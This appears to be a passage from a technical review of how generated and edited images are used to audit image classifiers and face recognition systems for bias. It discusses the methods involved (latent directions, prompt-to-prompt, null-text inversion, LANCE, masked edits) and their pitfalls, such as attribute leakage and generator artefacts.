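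The evidence from synthetic faces on the cause of the gap is mixed. Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two methods mainly to hair. Dark-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits had short hair more often than light-skinned women, so a classifier that uses short hair to identify men will appear to do badly on dark skin. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) also lists hairstyle among the main proposed causes of the lower accuracy on women.

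Figures from Muthukumar and colleagues suggest that hair length explains only part of the accuracy gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned women. In their copy of the benchmark, 72% of dark-skinned women and 46% of light-skinned women had short hair. IBM's classifier was right about 75% of the dark-skinned women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair. If only 46% of the dark-skinned women had had short hair, the classifier's accuracy on them would have been about four points higher (26% of the 17-point difference), but the gap between the two groups was 16 points.

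Muthukumar and colleagues also trained new classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair, and the gap remained. With one set of image features, these classifiers were right about 66% of dark-skinned women and 80% of light-skinned women; with a better set, about 80% and more than 95%. A gap can therefore arise without hair, but IBM's classifier may still have relied on hair, since the cropped pictures went to different classifiers. The researchers suspect that differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks contribute to the gap, as does makeup, which their classifier treated as strong evidence that a face was a woman's.

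A generator may also be least reliable on face shape. StyleGAN2 produced mostly white-looking faces when given random codes, and Balakrishnan and colleagues could not tell which kinds of face it was unable to produce. If its dark-skinned faces kept the proportions of its light-skinned ones, the grids would isolate the effect of skin colour fairly well, but their faces would not resemble the members of parliament whom the commercial classifiers mislabelled. Balakrishnan and colleagues also used the grids to test only two research networks and none of the products in *Gender Shades*.

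The synthetic faces support, at most, the claim that skin colour, separated from everything that usually accompanies it, had little average effect on those two networks. This is compatible with Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 warning. Both follow-up studies came from companies with an interest in the subject, one from IBM and the other from Amazon Web Services, where all four of its authors had posts. This alone is no reason to doubt the measurements.

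### Do two pictures show the same person?

A face recognition system turns each picture into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system reports a match. It can make a *false match* by matching pictures of two different people, or a *false non-match* by rejecting two pictures of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

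In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) extended the latent-direction method to face recognition systems. A synthetic face has no identity, so they had to establish whether two faces counted as the same person before they could judge a system's answer. They generated six versions of each of 100 random starting faces, a man and a woman of each apparent race (white, Black and East Asian). They then varied the pose, lighting, expression and age of each version, which gave 10,200 faces. From these they formed 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show two different people of the same race and gender.

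Nine people judged every pair, and the researchers discarded the two highest and two lowest answers and averaged the other five. Together with ratings of the individual faces, these judgments came to 555,000 annotations. To find the directions, the researchers used a classifier to label race and gender in 100,000 generated faces, a shortcut the earlier study had avoided. People then checked the results, but the directions may still have picked up some of the classifier's biases.

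The three systems tested were public research models. All three had the lowest error rates on white faces. One did markedly worse on Black women when the pose varied, and all three did worst on Black men when age varied. Changes in pose and expression affected the systems more than changes in age and lighting.

This is consistent with the weak effect of skin tone on gender labels, because Liang and colleagues tested a different task and moved along directions for race, which can change facial features as well as colour. Their comparison between races also differs from an ordinary attribute edit. Changing a face's apparent race changes who it seems to be, which changes the right answer for the pair, so they had to compare error rates between groups of pairs that started from the same 100 faces.

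In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) reused these faces to test CLIP. They found small, unintended differences in brightness between the versions of different race and gender, which could affect a model. They also measured how strongly CLIP associated each face with phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person". Changing the smile altered these scores more than changing the age did, and lighting mattered about as much as age. Someone comparing younger and older people in ordinary photographs could therefore mistake an effect of smiling for an effect of age.

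Some later face audits report more precise results than their data support. For *GANDiff-FR*, Reaj, Fahad and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 faces with a GAN and changed their pose, lighting and expression with a diffusion model. They attribute 42% of the remaining bias in face recognition to lighting, 31% to pose and 27% to expression. These shares add up to 100%, leaving nothing for face shape, skin tone or any other attribute they did not edit, and they do not explain how they estimated the shares. They also report that the gap in correct matches between the best and worst groups was 6.3 points with one system and 2.5 with another, but the accuracies they list for each group give gaps of 4.4 and 1.3 points.

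### Replacing the human raters

Paying people to check every face limits how many attributes an audit can cover. *Counterface* (Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues, 2026) uses software to check the faces instead. Its dataset, CounterFace, covers 20 attributes, including sunglasses, beards, hair colour and makeup, for men and women in four ethnic groups.

The researchers generated the starting faces with a diffusion model. They put celebrity names in the prompts so that the faces would differ from one another but each would stay consistent across several pictures. They edited each face with either StyleCLIP, which changes a GAN's latent code, or SEGA, which steers a diffusion model, producing 144,000 candidate pairs. Software accepted a pair only if the edited face had no visible distortions, the intended attribute had changed, and no other listed attribute had changed unless it was naturally related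 to the edit. For the last two checks, the researchers asked commercial vision-language models such as GPT-4o whether each attribute was present.

Of the 26,733 pairs that met the first two conditions, only 11,821 met the third. In more than half of the apparently successful edits, another attribute had changed too.

The checks are fallible. Ramesh and colleagues chose a model for each combination of attribute and group by its agreement with people on just ten faces. When people later reviewed a sample of accepted pairs, at least one reviewer agreed with the software on 84% of them, but a majority agreed on only 63%. The results for identity were much better, with a majority seeing the same person in 95% of the pairs surveyed. The researchers did not use face recognition software to check identity, because that would have filled the dataset with faces that such software already handles well.

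They tested six systems, including the commercial services of Amazon and Face++, and set each system's threshold so that it falsely matched 0.1% of pairs of different people. Amazon's service was among the best, with no false non-matches in more than 100 of the 160 combinations. Its failures were concentrated in a few edits and groups. The table gives its false non-match rate, in percent:

| Edit | East Asian men | East Asian women | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
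|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 24 | 29 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Face mask | 13 | 19 | 3 | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Thick beard | 24 | 56 | 3 | 40 | 0 | 28 |

Most cells contain 75 pairs, so 3% is two faces and small differences between cells mean little, but the gap between 3% and 24% for sunglasses is too large to dismiss. Edits to skin tone caused no failures in Amazon's service and only small increases in the others, though the software that checked those edits was unreliable for East Asian women. When the researchers lowered the thresholds to allow 1% false matches, most failures disappeared, but masks, sunglasses and beards on women still caused some.

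A low rate in this table does not necessarily mean that a system works well for a group. Both images in every CounterFace pair show the same person, so the dataset cannot measure false matches. A system that scores all Black men's faces as fairly similar would rarely reject a true pair but would confuse strangers more often. The researchers set each threshold using pairs from all groups together, which would not have exposed a difference in false matches between groups. False matches are the more dangerous error in police work. Buolamwini and Gebru warned that a confident misidentification there could lead to a wrongful accusation.

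Ramesh and colleagues also repeated the tests on all the pairs that had passed the first two checks, to measure how much the third mattered. Error rates rose for most combinations in all six systems, slightly for hairstyles and hair colour and considerably for beards, masks and sunglasses. Without the third check, auditors would have blamed the beard or the sunglasses for the extra errors.

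## Edits written in words

To move a face along a latent direction, an auditor needs a generator trained on faces and, for each attribute, ratings of thousands of generated pictures. Generators that make pictures from captions are more flexible, because they are trained on pictures of almost anything and an auditor can describe an attribute in words.

Changing one word of a generated picture's caption and generating again usually changes the rest of the picture too. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) generated a picture from the words "lemon cake", then replaced "lemon" with "pumpkin" and generated again from the same random noise. The second picture had a different layout and a differently shaped cake. If a classifier gave different answers to two such pictures, nobody could tell whether the pumpkin caused the difference.

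### How words reach the picture

A diffusion model typically removes the noise over about 50 steps. Stable Diffusion, the public model behind most of the methods below, works on a compressed code, and an autoencoder converts between this code and pixels. At every step the model estimates the noise twice, once with the caption ($\varepsilon_C$) and once with an empty caption ($\varepsilon_\varnothing$), and exaggerates the difference:

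$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\varepsilon_C - \varepsilon_\varnothing)$$

This is called guidance, and $w$ sets its strength. The default in Stable Diffusion is 7.5. If the estimate for one number in the code is 0.3 with the caption and 0.2 without it, the model uses 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.95.

The caption affects the picture through *cross-attention*. For each location in the unfinished picture, the model computes a weight for every word, and the weights add up to one. The location then receives a weighted average of the words' contents, which are lists of numbers the model computes from the caption. At a location on top of the cake, the weights might be 0.7 for "lemon" and 0.3 for "cake". The weights for one word, laid out over the picture, form its *attention map*. Using Google's generator Imagen, Hertz and colleagues found that these maps largely determine the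 picture's layout, and that the layout is settled in the early steps.

*Prompt-to-prompt* editing uses this. The model generates both pictures side by side from the same noise. At each step it overwrites the second picture's attention maps with the first picture's, but keeps the contents of the new words. The location on top of the cake now has an attention weight of 0.7 on "pumpkin", and the result is a pumpkin cake with the shape and position of the lemon cake. The lemons in the background also turn into pumpkins, which an auditor who wanted to change only the cake would have to notice.

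The user chooses how many steps the model copies the maps for. If it copies them at every step, a request to turn a bicycle into a car can produce another bicycle. If it never copies them, the whole picture changes. When the user adds a word to the caption, such as "crushed" before "car", the model copies only the maps of the words that both captions share. Multiplying one word's map by a number between −2 and 2 strengthens or weakens that word's effect, so the same mountain can have more or less snow.

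### From generated pictures to photographs

Prompt-to-prompt requires the noise that a picture was generated from, which a photograph does not have. *Inversion* finds a substitute by running the denoising steps backwards, from the photograph to something close to pure noise. Each backward step introduces a small error, which is negligible without guidance. Guidance magnifies these errors, so the regenerated picture can differ visibly from the photograph. Hertz and colleagues could reduce the distortion by weakening the guidance, but then they could no longer make large edits.

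Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023) solved this problem in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*. They first invert the photograph with its caption and no extra guidance ($w = 1$), and record the code at every step, $z^*_T, \dots, z^*_0$. Then they denoise from $z^*_T$ with full guidance. At each step $t$, before moving on, they adjust the numbers that represent the empty caption, $\varnothing_t$, so that the next code lands as close as possible to the recorded one:

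$$\min_{\varnothing_t}\ \bigl\| z^*_{t-1} - z_{t-1}(\bar z_t, \varnothing_t, C) \bigr\|^2$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the code that the corrected process has reached, and $C$ represents the real caption. The correction leaves the model and the real caption unchanged, so changing a word still works as it does in a generated picture. It takes about a minute per photograph on one high-end graphics processor, and a user can then make any number of edits. On 100 captioned photographs, the reconstructions came close to the limit set by the autoencoder, which loses some detail even without edits.

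The correction works even with a caption from another photograph, but editing does not. The print on a shirt can be changed only if the original caption mentions it, because otherwise no attention map shows where the print is.

In the earlier example, the recorded path followed the caption's estimate, 0.3, whereas guidance gives 0.95. To bring the guided estimate back to 0.3, the adjustment must make the empty caption give 0.3 too, which leaves no difference to exaggerate. *Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) therefore skips the adjustment and replaces the empty caption with the original one. The published version, *Negative Prompt Inversion* (2025), reports reconstructions visually equivalent to those of null-text inversion at more than 30 times the speed. When a user then changes the caption, the model exaggerates the difference between the old wording and the new, as an editor should. Null-text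 inversion is still in use, however. *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) adapts it to adjust the strength of effects such as a watercolour filter on real photographs.

### LANCE, step by step

LANCE, the system by Prabhu and colleagues that turned huskies into schnauzers, combines these methods into an audit that needs no human-written captions. It has the following steps.

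1. BLIP-2, a captioning model, describes the photograph in at least 20 words.
2. A language model changes one thing in the caption: its subject, its object, an adjective, the background (including the weather), or the domain, meaning whether the picture is a photo, a painting or a sculpture. For example, it moves a hockey puck from a wooden table to a marble one.
3. A filter removes the new caption if the changed words are too close in meaning to the correct label, so that a "dog" does not become a "cat". It also removes changes that hardly alter the meaning.
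4. Stable Diffusion edits the photograph by null-text inversion and prompt-to-prompt.
5. CLIP checks the result. The change from the old picture to the new one must point in roughly the same direction as the change from the old caption to the new one, and the new picture must match the new caption better than the old.

The language model in step 2 is LLaMA-7B, which Prabhu and colleagues trained further on about 600 caption changes written by GPT-3.5 turbo. They checked 500 of LLaMA-7B's changes by hand and found that 89% altered the kind of thing requested. Step 4 has a setting for how much of the original structure the edit keeps, and its best value differs between photographs. Replacing a background, for instance, requires keeping less. LANCE therefore tries several values and uses the check in step 5 to choose among them.

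They tested it on Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet categories for which classifiers are known to lean heavily on context. Besides the edits, they ran a reconstruction control and a baseline in which a language model replaced one random word of the caption. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 56.3 |
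| Reconstructions | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| One random word changed | 78.8 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 50.1 |
| LANCE edits | 74.0 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 48.3 |

Passing photographs through the pipeline without editing them hardly reduced performance, so the drops came from the edits. Random changes barely affected ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt but accounted for about three quarters of CLIP's drop.

Background edits changed the models' confidence in the correct category the most, followed by changes of domain. This ranking uses the size of the change in either direction, so edits that made a model more confident also count. Background edits also change more of the picture than, say, a new adjective does, which may partly explain why they ranked first.

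To find failures specific to one category, Prabhu and colleagues grouped similar word changes and looked for the groups that changed ResNet-50's confidence most. Its confidence in "howler monkey" depended on the background colour, and its confidence in "seat belt" depended on the type of vehicle, although the vehicle is barely visible in the pictures. For "dog sled", confidence dropped sharply even when the huskies were replaced with other breeds that commonly pull sleds. Rarity in the training photographs was a plausible explanation for the schnauzers, but it fits these breeds less well. The network seems to have learned to associate the category with harnessed huskies rather than sled dogs in general.

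### How much could changed labels explain?

The drops of 4 to 8 points count as mistakes only if the original labels are still correct. Prabhu and colleagues asked 15 people to rate 50 of the edited pictures, and on average the raters found the original label still plausible for 95%. A classifier may have been right to change its answer on the other 5%.

If ResNet-50 had been as accurate on the originals of those pictures as on the rest, and had given none of the edited versions the old label, changed labels would account for 4.0 points (5% of 79.9) of its 5.9-point drop. The same calculation gives 4.3 of 6.4 points for ViT-B, 2.8 of 8.0 for CLIP, and 4.3 for ConvNeXt, which is more than its whole drop of 4.2.

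A sample of 50 is also too small to establish the 5%, which corresponds to two or three pictures. The true share of changed labels could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 15%. At 1%, changed labels would explain less than one point of each model's drop, and at 15% they could explain the entire drop for all four. Settling the matter would require checking the label of every edited picture. That was feasible, since Prabhu and colleagues looked through all 781 by hand, though for offensive content rather than changed labels.

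Some label changes that got through are easy to recognise. For the category "space bar", the system turned a typewriter into a stapler, which has no space bar. It also produced a purple howler monkey, though howlers are nearly always black or reddish. Other edits kept the label but changed too much else. In a picture labelled "miniskirt", turning a woman into a "middle-aged woman" also changed her clothes. Turning a woman into a lifeguard made her muscular and changed her apparent gender.

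Other errors make the drop too small, because failed edits that leave the photograph nearly intact still count towards the average. Raters scored how well the edits carried out the requested change at 3.7 out of 5 on average, and only 3.3 for backgrounds, where the editor sometimes changed the wrong part of the picture.

The accuracy figures also do not compare matched pairs. The published percentages fit 576 original photographs and 781 edits, so some photographs must have supplied several edits. There were also many more edits for "swimming cap" than for "hockey puck". If the photographs that supplied more edits were harder to classify to begin with, accuracy would fall even if the edits had no effect. The changes in confidence avoid this problem because they compare each edit with its own original, so they are better evidence that some edits affect these models than the drop in accuracy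 is. The dog-sled result, where the label is not in doubt, is probably the most useful finding.

### Editors that follow instructions

LANCE needs a caption that mentions the right things, a slow inversion, and a setting tuned for each picture. Newer editors need none of these. They take a photograph and an instruction such as "replace the huskies with schnauzers" and produce the edited picture directly.

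*FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes one such editor, made by the company Black Forest Labs. The team started from a model that generates pictures from text and trained it further on millions of examples, each consisting of a source picture, an instruction and the desired result. The network receives the code of the source picture alongside the unfinished new one, with a marker separating the two, so it can copy from the source at every step. The method doesn't need to estimate which noise the photograph might have come from. Producing a picture of about a million pixels takes 3 to 5 seconds, whereas null-text inversion alone takes a minute.

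It also loses less in compression. Batifol and colleagues passed 4,096 ImageNet photographs through their autoencoder and the original Stable Diffusion one, without editing them. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, the standard measure of pixel error, was 31.1 decibels for theirs and 25.0 for the older one, so theirs had roughly a quarter of the squared error. This is an improvement for auditors because any edit made in the compressed code includes this loss.

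However, the instruction describes only the change, so such a model learns what to preserve from what stayed the same in its training examples. Batifol and colleagues report that people rated their model best at local edits, on a benchmark the company built from users' requests, and that it kept faces recognisable over repeated edits. Customers want these qualities, but an auditor also needs the shadows and camera angle to stay the same, and the comparison of Gemini, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 described earlier found that current editors still change them.

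Recent audits deal with this by checking each edit after it is made. In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), from Mercedes-Benz, ask a vision-language model a question about a picture and have it explain its answer. They then use Gemini 3 Pro Image and FLUX.2 Max to edit the evidence the explanation cites, and ask again. Some edits, such as turning a red traffic light green, should change the answer, so not all of them are attribute edits, but the editing problem is the same.

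The check first locates the object to be changed, and a segmentation network marks the pixels that belong to it. Software then aligns the original and edited pictures, to allow for small shifts, and counts the pixels that changed. It accepts an edit if more than 10% of the object's pixels changed and fewer than 30% of the other pixels did. Ding and colleagues retry each failed edit once, which succeeds about a fifth of the time, and exclude those that fail again. The 30% limit is generous. If the object fills a tenth of the picture, an accepted edit can change pixels outside the object that cover almost 27% of the picture, more than twice the object's area.

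They also tested whether the choice of editor affects the results, scoring from 0 to 1 how consistently Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to the edits. With one language model as the judge, the score was 0.61 for edits by Gemini's image model and 0.60 for edits by FLUX.2 Max. With another judge, the scores were 0.53 and 0.54, so the judge mattered considerably more than the editor. The agreement between the editors makes it less likely that a quirk of one of them produced the result, though both could still make the same mistake.

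### Painting inside a mask

In a *masked edit*, also called inpainting, the auditor marks a region of the photograph and the generator fills it to match a text description, leaving the rest unchanged. This does not require inversion. To edit the background, the auditor marks everything except the object the classifier has to recognise.

The disadvantage of a mask is that the generator has no information about what was inside the masked region. When Mokady and colleagues asked several inpainting systems to replace the apples in a basket with kittens, the basket changed size. For the same reason, a mask doesn't help with changing an object's texture while keeping its shape, which prompt-to-prompt can do. A mask works well for replacing a background or a whole object, and an instruction works well for changing the colour of a coat or the expression on a face, provided that someone checks the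 rest of the picture for unintended changes.

### New pictures instead of edited ones

*Dataset Interfaces*, by Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), instead generates every test picture from scratch. The generated objects may differ from those in the dataset, however. Vendrow and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and an ImageNet classifier recognised the plate in only 2% of the results. The classifier may depend less on background than this suggests, because almost all the generated plates were also empty, whereas plates in ImageNet usually hold food.

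To match the dataset, they used textual inversion, which is unrelated to the inversion of photographs. It keeps the generator fixed and searches for a new "word" that makes the generator reproduce a given set of pictures. The word is a list of numbers in the space where the generator represents its vocabulary. They learned one word for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. A caption can then combine one of these words with ordinary English, as in "a photo of a [plate-word] in the grass".

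With the learned word, the classifier was right on 90% of ordinary plates, 75% of plates in the grass and 6% of empty plates. Photographs of real plates taken for the study, with and without food, on a table and on grass, supported the conclusion that the classifier depended mostly on the food. The simple caption had changed two things at once.

Vendrow and colleagues generated pictures showing 23 changes in attributes such as background, weather, lighting and style. Across many classifiers, those that did better on ordinary pictures also tended to do better when the background changed. This link was much weaker when the lighting changed, for example to dusk or studio lights.

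CLIP was used to discard pictures that didn't show the object or the requested change. About 80% of the pictures in the grass passed, and 60% of those in the water. CLIP may fail to recognise an object because the picture is bad or because it is hard, and removing the hard pictures makes the classifiers look more robust.

This method can show an object in a new pose that suits its surroundings, which is hard to do while preserving a photograph. But it doesn't produce matched pairs of images, so its comparisons have the same weakness as comparisons between sorted photographs.

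## When an edit changes more than it should

An image editor can make the requested change perfectly and still spoil an audit by changing something else, such as adding a beard when asked only to lengthen a man's hair. Auditors have to watch for four faults of this kind.

*Entanglement* is a generator's tendency to change attributes together, as StyleGAN2 did with hair length and apparent gender. In *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025), a face editor called PPE added bangs to a man's portrait but also gave him make-up and made him look like a different person. With women, it tended to strengthen the make-up. According to *AttDiff-GAN* (2026), two other editors, HFGI and StyleRes, changed a person's apparent gender when they removed a smile. Both papers promote a competing editor and print selected examples, so they show that the fault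 occurs but not how often.

*Attribute leakage* occurs when editing one attribute unintentionally changes another. Shukla shows edits to a smile, eye colour or hair that also changed the clothing or the background. Entanglement is the usual cause, but there are others. When kittens replaced the apples in a basket, the basket changed size because a mask had hidden the original basket from the generator.

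A *label change* makes the original label wrong, so a model that changes its answer has made no mistake. People can easily check for this in photographs of everyday objects such as staplers, and raters judged that the original label still fitted 95% of a sample of LANCE's edits. It is harder to check in medical images. Neural networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, which people cannot do. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, therefore edit that attribute to test whether diagnostic models depend on it. They warn that the generator could add anatomical details that a diagnostic model takes for disease, and they recommend that radiologists inspect the edited images.

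A *generator artefact* is a trace left by image generation that a model may react to, whatever attribute was edited. Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, showed that models can learn to use such traces. They wanted to stop models from inferring gender from the surroundings, so they had a diffusion model repaint the people in everyday photographs as men or as women. One training set combined the real photographs with versions in which the person had the other gender, and another contained only repainted pictures. To look for artefacts, the researchers then repainted a random body part, such as a hand or the head, in the test photographs. The true ratio of men to women stayed at 2.3. The table gives the ratio in the models' predictions before and after the repainting:

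| Model | Trained on real photographs | Trained on real and repainted | Trained on repainted only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (classifier) | 3.5 → 3.0 | 3.7 → 1.5 | 1.9 → 1.8 |
| Swin-T (classifier) | 3.1 → 2.6 | 3.2 → 0.6 | 2.1 → 2.0 |
| ClipCap (writes captions) | 2.3 → 2.5 | 2.5 → 0.8 | 1.7 → 1.6 |
| BLIP-2 (writes captions) | 2.3 → 2.4 | 2.3 → 1.8 | 1.8 → 1.7 |

Women were the minority in the photographs, so most of the repainted people added to them were women. The models in the middle column had learned to associate traces of repainting with women. In the last column, every training picture had such traces, so the traces didn't help predict gender.

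Most audits test models like those in the first column, whose predictions changed by 4% to 16%. Some of that change may not come from artefacts, since repainting a head can remove real evidence of gender. Artefacts seem to be a greater danger when a model's training data included generated pictures (middle column).

### Correlations that the generator and the model share

Entanglement tends to change attributes that the model uses, whereas random side effects would mostly change things it ignores. A generator trained on portraits from the web learns which attributes occur together, and a classifier trained on similar portraits learns to use the same combinations as evidence. If long hair and make-up often occur together in both collections, the generator adds make-up when it lengthens hair, and the classifier treats the make-up as evidence that the person is a woman. The edit then makes hair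 seem more important to the classifier than it is. People who check the edited images may miss the added make-up because a long-haired woman wearing make-up looks ordinary.

Ma and colleagues measured the effect of such unwanted changes on artificial numerical data, for which they knew the true answer. They trained 1,000 classifiers on data that mixed a sensitive attribute with other features, although only the other features determined the label. Their method compresses each example into a code, shifts the code until it no longer reveals the attribute, and then generates a version of the example for each value of the attribute. In the simplest of six tasks, it flagged about 5% of the classifiers that nearly ignored the attribute, which is the false-alarm rate their statistical test allows. Without the shift, it flagged at least 25%. Across all six tasks, the full method still flagged an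 average of 22% of such classifiers, though some of these did depend slightly on the attribute.

Removing the attribute from the code can itself cause leakage. If a disease is more common in one group, signs of the disease help predict the group, so a method that removes everything predictive of the group may remove those signs. The generator would then fill them in based on the requested group.

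An auditor who can measure an unintended change can make a first estimate of its effect. Suppose a hair edit lowers a classifier's accuracy by 6 points over 1,000 matched pairs, but also adds make-up in 200 of them. A separate edit that adds only make-up lowers accuracy by 10 points. If the two effects add, make-up accounts for 0.2 × 10 = 2 of the 6 points, and hair for the other 4.

The same pairs can be used to test whether the effects of hair and make-up add. If they do, accuracy falls by 4 points on the 800 pairs without new make-up (32 extra errors) and by 14 points on the other 200 (28 extra errors), for a total of 60 extra errors, or 6 points overall. If accuracy instead fell by only 1 point on the 800 pairs, 52 of the 60 extra errors would come from the other 200. That would be a fall of 26 points on those 200, so the combination of hair and make-up would matter far more than either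 alone.

Reporting the result for only the 800 clean pairs could mislead, because the generator may add make-up to some kinds of faces more often than others. If it adds make-up mostly to young women, the clean pairs show mostly men and older women, and the result may not hold for anyone else. The 10-point figure may also be misleading, since the make-up edit can change other features too, or apply make-up more heavily than the hair edit does.

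### Reconstruction controls

If $x$ is the original image, $x^r$ the version that a reconstruction control produces and $x'$ the edited image, the measured change has two parts:

$$f(x') - f(x) = \bigl[f(x') - f(x^r)\bigr] + \bigl[f(x^r) - f(x)\bigr]$$

The second part is the effect of the pipeline alone. An auditor can remove it by comparing the edited image with the reconstruction instead of the original. Ma and colleagues did this with ImageCFGen, a method they compared with their own. Ramesh and colleagues also used the reconstructed face as the unedited image in a pair when they edited with StyleCLIP.

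The control rules out compression or inversion alone as the cause of the model's new answer. It can't detect faults that appear only when an attribute changes, including all leakage and all label changes.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses a random image change, made without a generator, as a control. The researchers train classifiers to recognise fluid around the lungs, using data in which the diagnosis correlates more or less strongly with the view from which the X-ray was taken. They then edit the view and compare each classifier's response with its response to the random change. This helps to show whether a classifier depends on the view or reacts to any disturbance of the image. Because they train at ten levels of correlation, they can also check that the measured sensitivity to the view rises with the correlation.

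### Ratings of every attribute, and regression

When an edit leaks into a known attribute, anyone who looks for the change can see it, and people mostly agree about what they see. Balakrishnan and colleagues collected five answers to each question, and for most attributes the median standard deviation of those answers was about a tenth of the scale.

Human ratings can show that an apparently successful edit also changed much else in the picture. In 300 of the photographs that Hirota and colleagues had repainted, people recognised the requested gender 94% of the time, but judged the objects that the person held or stood near to be similar to the original in only 9% of the pictures. The colours of the objects were similar in 7%. The researchers therefore generated 30 versions of each picture and used software to choose the one that best matched the caption and preserved the original objects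 and colours. Even among these chosen versions, only 57% had similar objects and 46% had similar colours.

People can rate only what they can see, and only the attributes on the questionnaire, which in Balakrishnan's study did not include earrings.

With ratings for every picture, an auditor can use regression to separate the effects. In the hair example, the regression would attribute about 4 points to hair. The method needs some pictures in which only the hair or only the make-up changed. If every hair edit also added make-up, no calculation on those pictures could separate the two effects.

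The result depends on three conditions that Balakrishnan and colleagues set out: an additive model must fit the data, it must include every relevant attribute, and it must exclude any attribute that the edited one influences. Even when an additive model fits, the coefficients from their logistic regression can't be subtracted from a fall in accuracy, because they measure changes in *log odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of errors to correct answers. A coefficient of 0.7, for example, doubles the odds of an error, which raises an error rate of 2% to about 4% but an error rate of 20% to 33%.

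The last condition is hard to apply here because hair seems to influence make-up, which changed along with the hair edit. Leaving make-up out of the regression gives the effect of the whole edit, 6 points. Including it gives the effect of hair alone, 4 points, which is what an audit of hair is meant to measure. The auditor can justify including make-up because the generator, not hair length, added it. But if the generator adds make-up mainly to young faces, and the classifier also makes more mistakes on young faces, the regression has to include age as well.

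### Masks

A mask can keep an edit from changing the rest of the picture. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (Sirotkin, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier methods let the context change along with the person. In one set of generated pictures, the word "tattoo" produced a shirtless man and the word "old" produced a black-and-white photograph. If a model responded differently to these pictures, the cause might have been the bare chest or the lack of colour.

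Sirotkin and colleagues developed a method that repaints only visible skin and leaves the clothes, hair, objects and background unchanged. One network finds the people in a photograph, another finds the skin, and an inpainting model fills the area where the two overlap, following a short prompt such as "A photo of a woman". The researchers applied the method to about 606,000 photographs of people, making a male and a female version of each.

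They then measured how often a CLIP model recognised the gender of the people in three sets of pictures, in percent:

| Pictures | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 78.39 | 92.82 | 14.43 |
| Only the skin repainted | 92.25 | 97.22 | 4.97 |
| Fully generated (Social Counterfactuals) | 99.46 | 99.92 | 0.46 |

CLIP made almost no mistakes on the fully generated pictures, perhaps because the generator surrounds men and women with the cues that CLIP uses to recognise them. An auditor who used only those pictures would have found almost no gap between men and women.

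Sirotkin and colleagues conclude that their method is better for auditing because its results are closer to those on real photographs. On this measure, though, it showed only about a third of the gap seen in the photographs. Real photographs are also a questionable standard, since the men and women in them differ in clothing and setting. A good matched edit should remove the part of the gap that those differences cause.

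Leaving the clothes unchanged also affects what the audit measures. Sirotkin and colleagues trained CLIP further on photographs with every person's skin repainted as the other gender. The model then recognised only 29.52% of men, compared with 95.66% after training on photographs repainted as the same gender. The researchers suggest that CLIP may recognise gender mainly by clothing and context. If so, an audit that changes only the skin will show a small effect and miss most of the features the model uses.

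The generator can still make unintended changes inside the mask. Sirotkin and colleagues note that it may add make-up to women and beards to men. It also gave everyone in a group photograph the same gender and occasionally added a digital camera for no apparent reason.

Edits made without a mask need to be checked afterwards, for example by counting the changed pixels, as Ding and colleagues do. This count can reject an edit that alters the whole scene, but it would miss an unintended earring, which covers too few pixels to exceed any reasonable limit.

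### New seeds and a second editor

An image generator starts from random noise, so the same request with a new random seed gives a slightly different picture. If a result disappears with a new seed, it probably came from an accidental change in the first picture. *Cultural Counterfactuals* (2026) ran this check on a sample of its pictures and found much the same results, but acknowledges that the check doesn't rule out artefacts altogether.

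They argue that artefacts are unlikely to be identical from one seed to the next, which is true of a smudge or a badly blended edge. But the models that Hirota and colleagues trained learned to recognise repainting across thousands of pictures, so the repainted pictures must have had something in common. Entanglement also survives a change of seed, because it comes from what the generator learned in training.

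A second editor can expose quirks of the first. This is especially useful when a team has trained a classifier on edited images to stop it from relying on a shortcut. If the team tests the classifier with the same editor, the classifier may pass because it has learned to give the expected answers on that editor's edits. For this reason, *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* uses one generator for training and an independent one for the audit.

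Two editors can share a fault because they learned from similar pictures. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) measured unrequested changes made by several current editors, including FLUX.2-dev, Qwen-Edit and Step1X-Edit. Depending on the editor, 62% to 71% of the edited portraits had lighter skin. This happened in 72–75% of portraits of Indian and Black people, 54% of portraits of East Asian people and 44% of portraits of white people. The editors changed the person's apparent race in 14% of portraits of Indian people and 1% of portraits of white people. These figures come from a balanced test set and don't estimate how often such changes happen in ordinary use, but the tendency appeared in every editor and for every type of request.

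Leakage that differs between groups is a particular problem for audits of bias. Suppose an auditor uses one of these editors to add glasses to portraits of Black and white people, and finds that a classifier changes its answer more often for Black people. The classifier may handle glasses worse on their faces, or the editor may have lightened their skin more often. If the editor caused the difference, a second editor with the same tendency would reproduce it and make the classifier seem more likely to be at fault.

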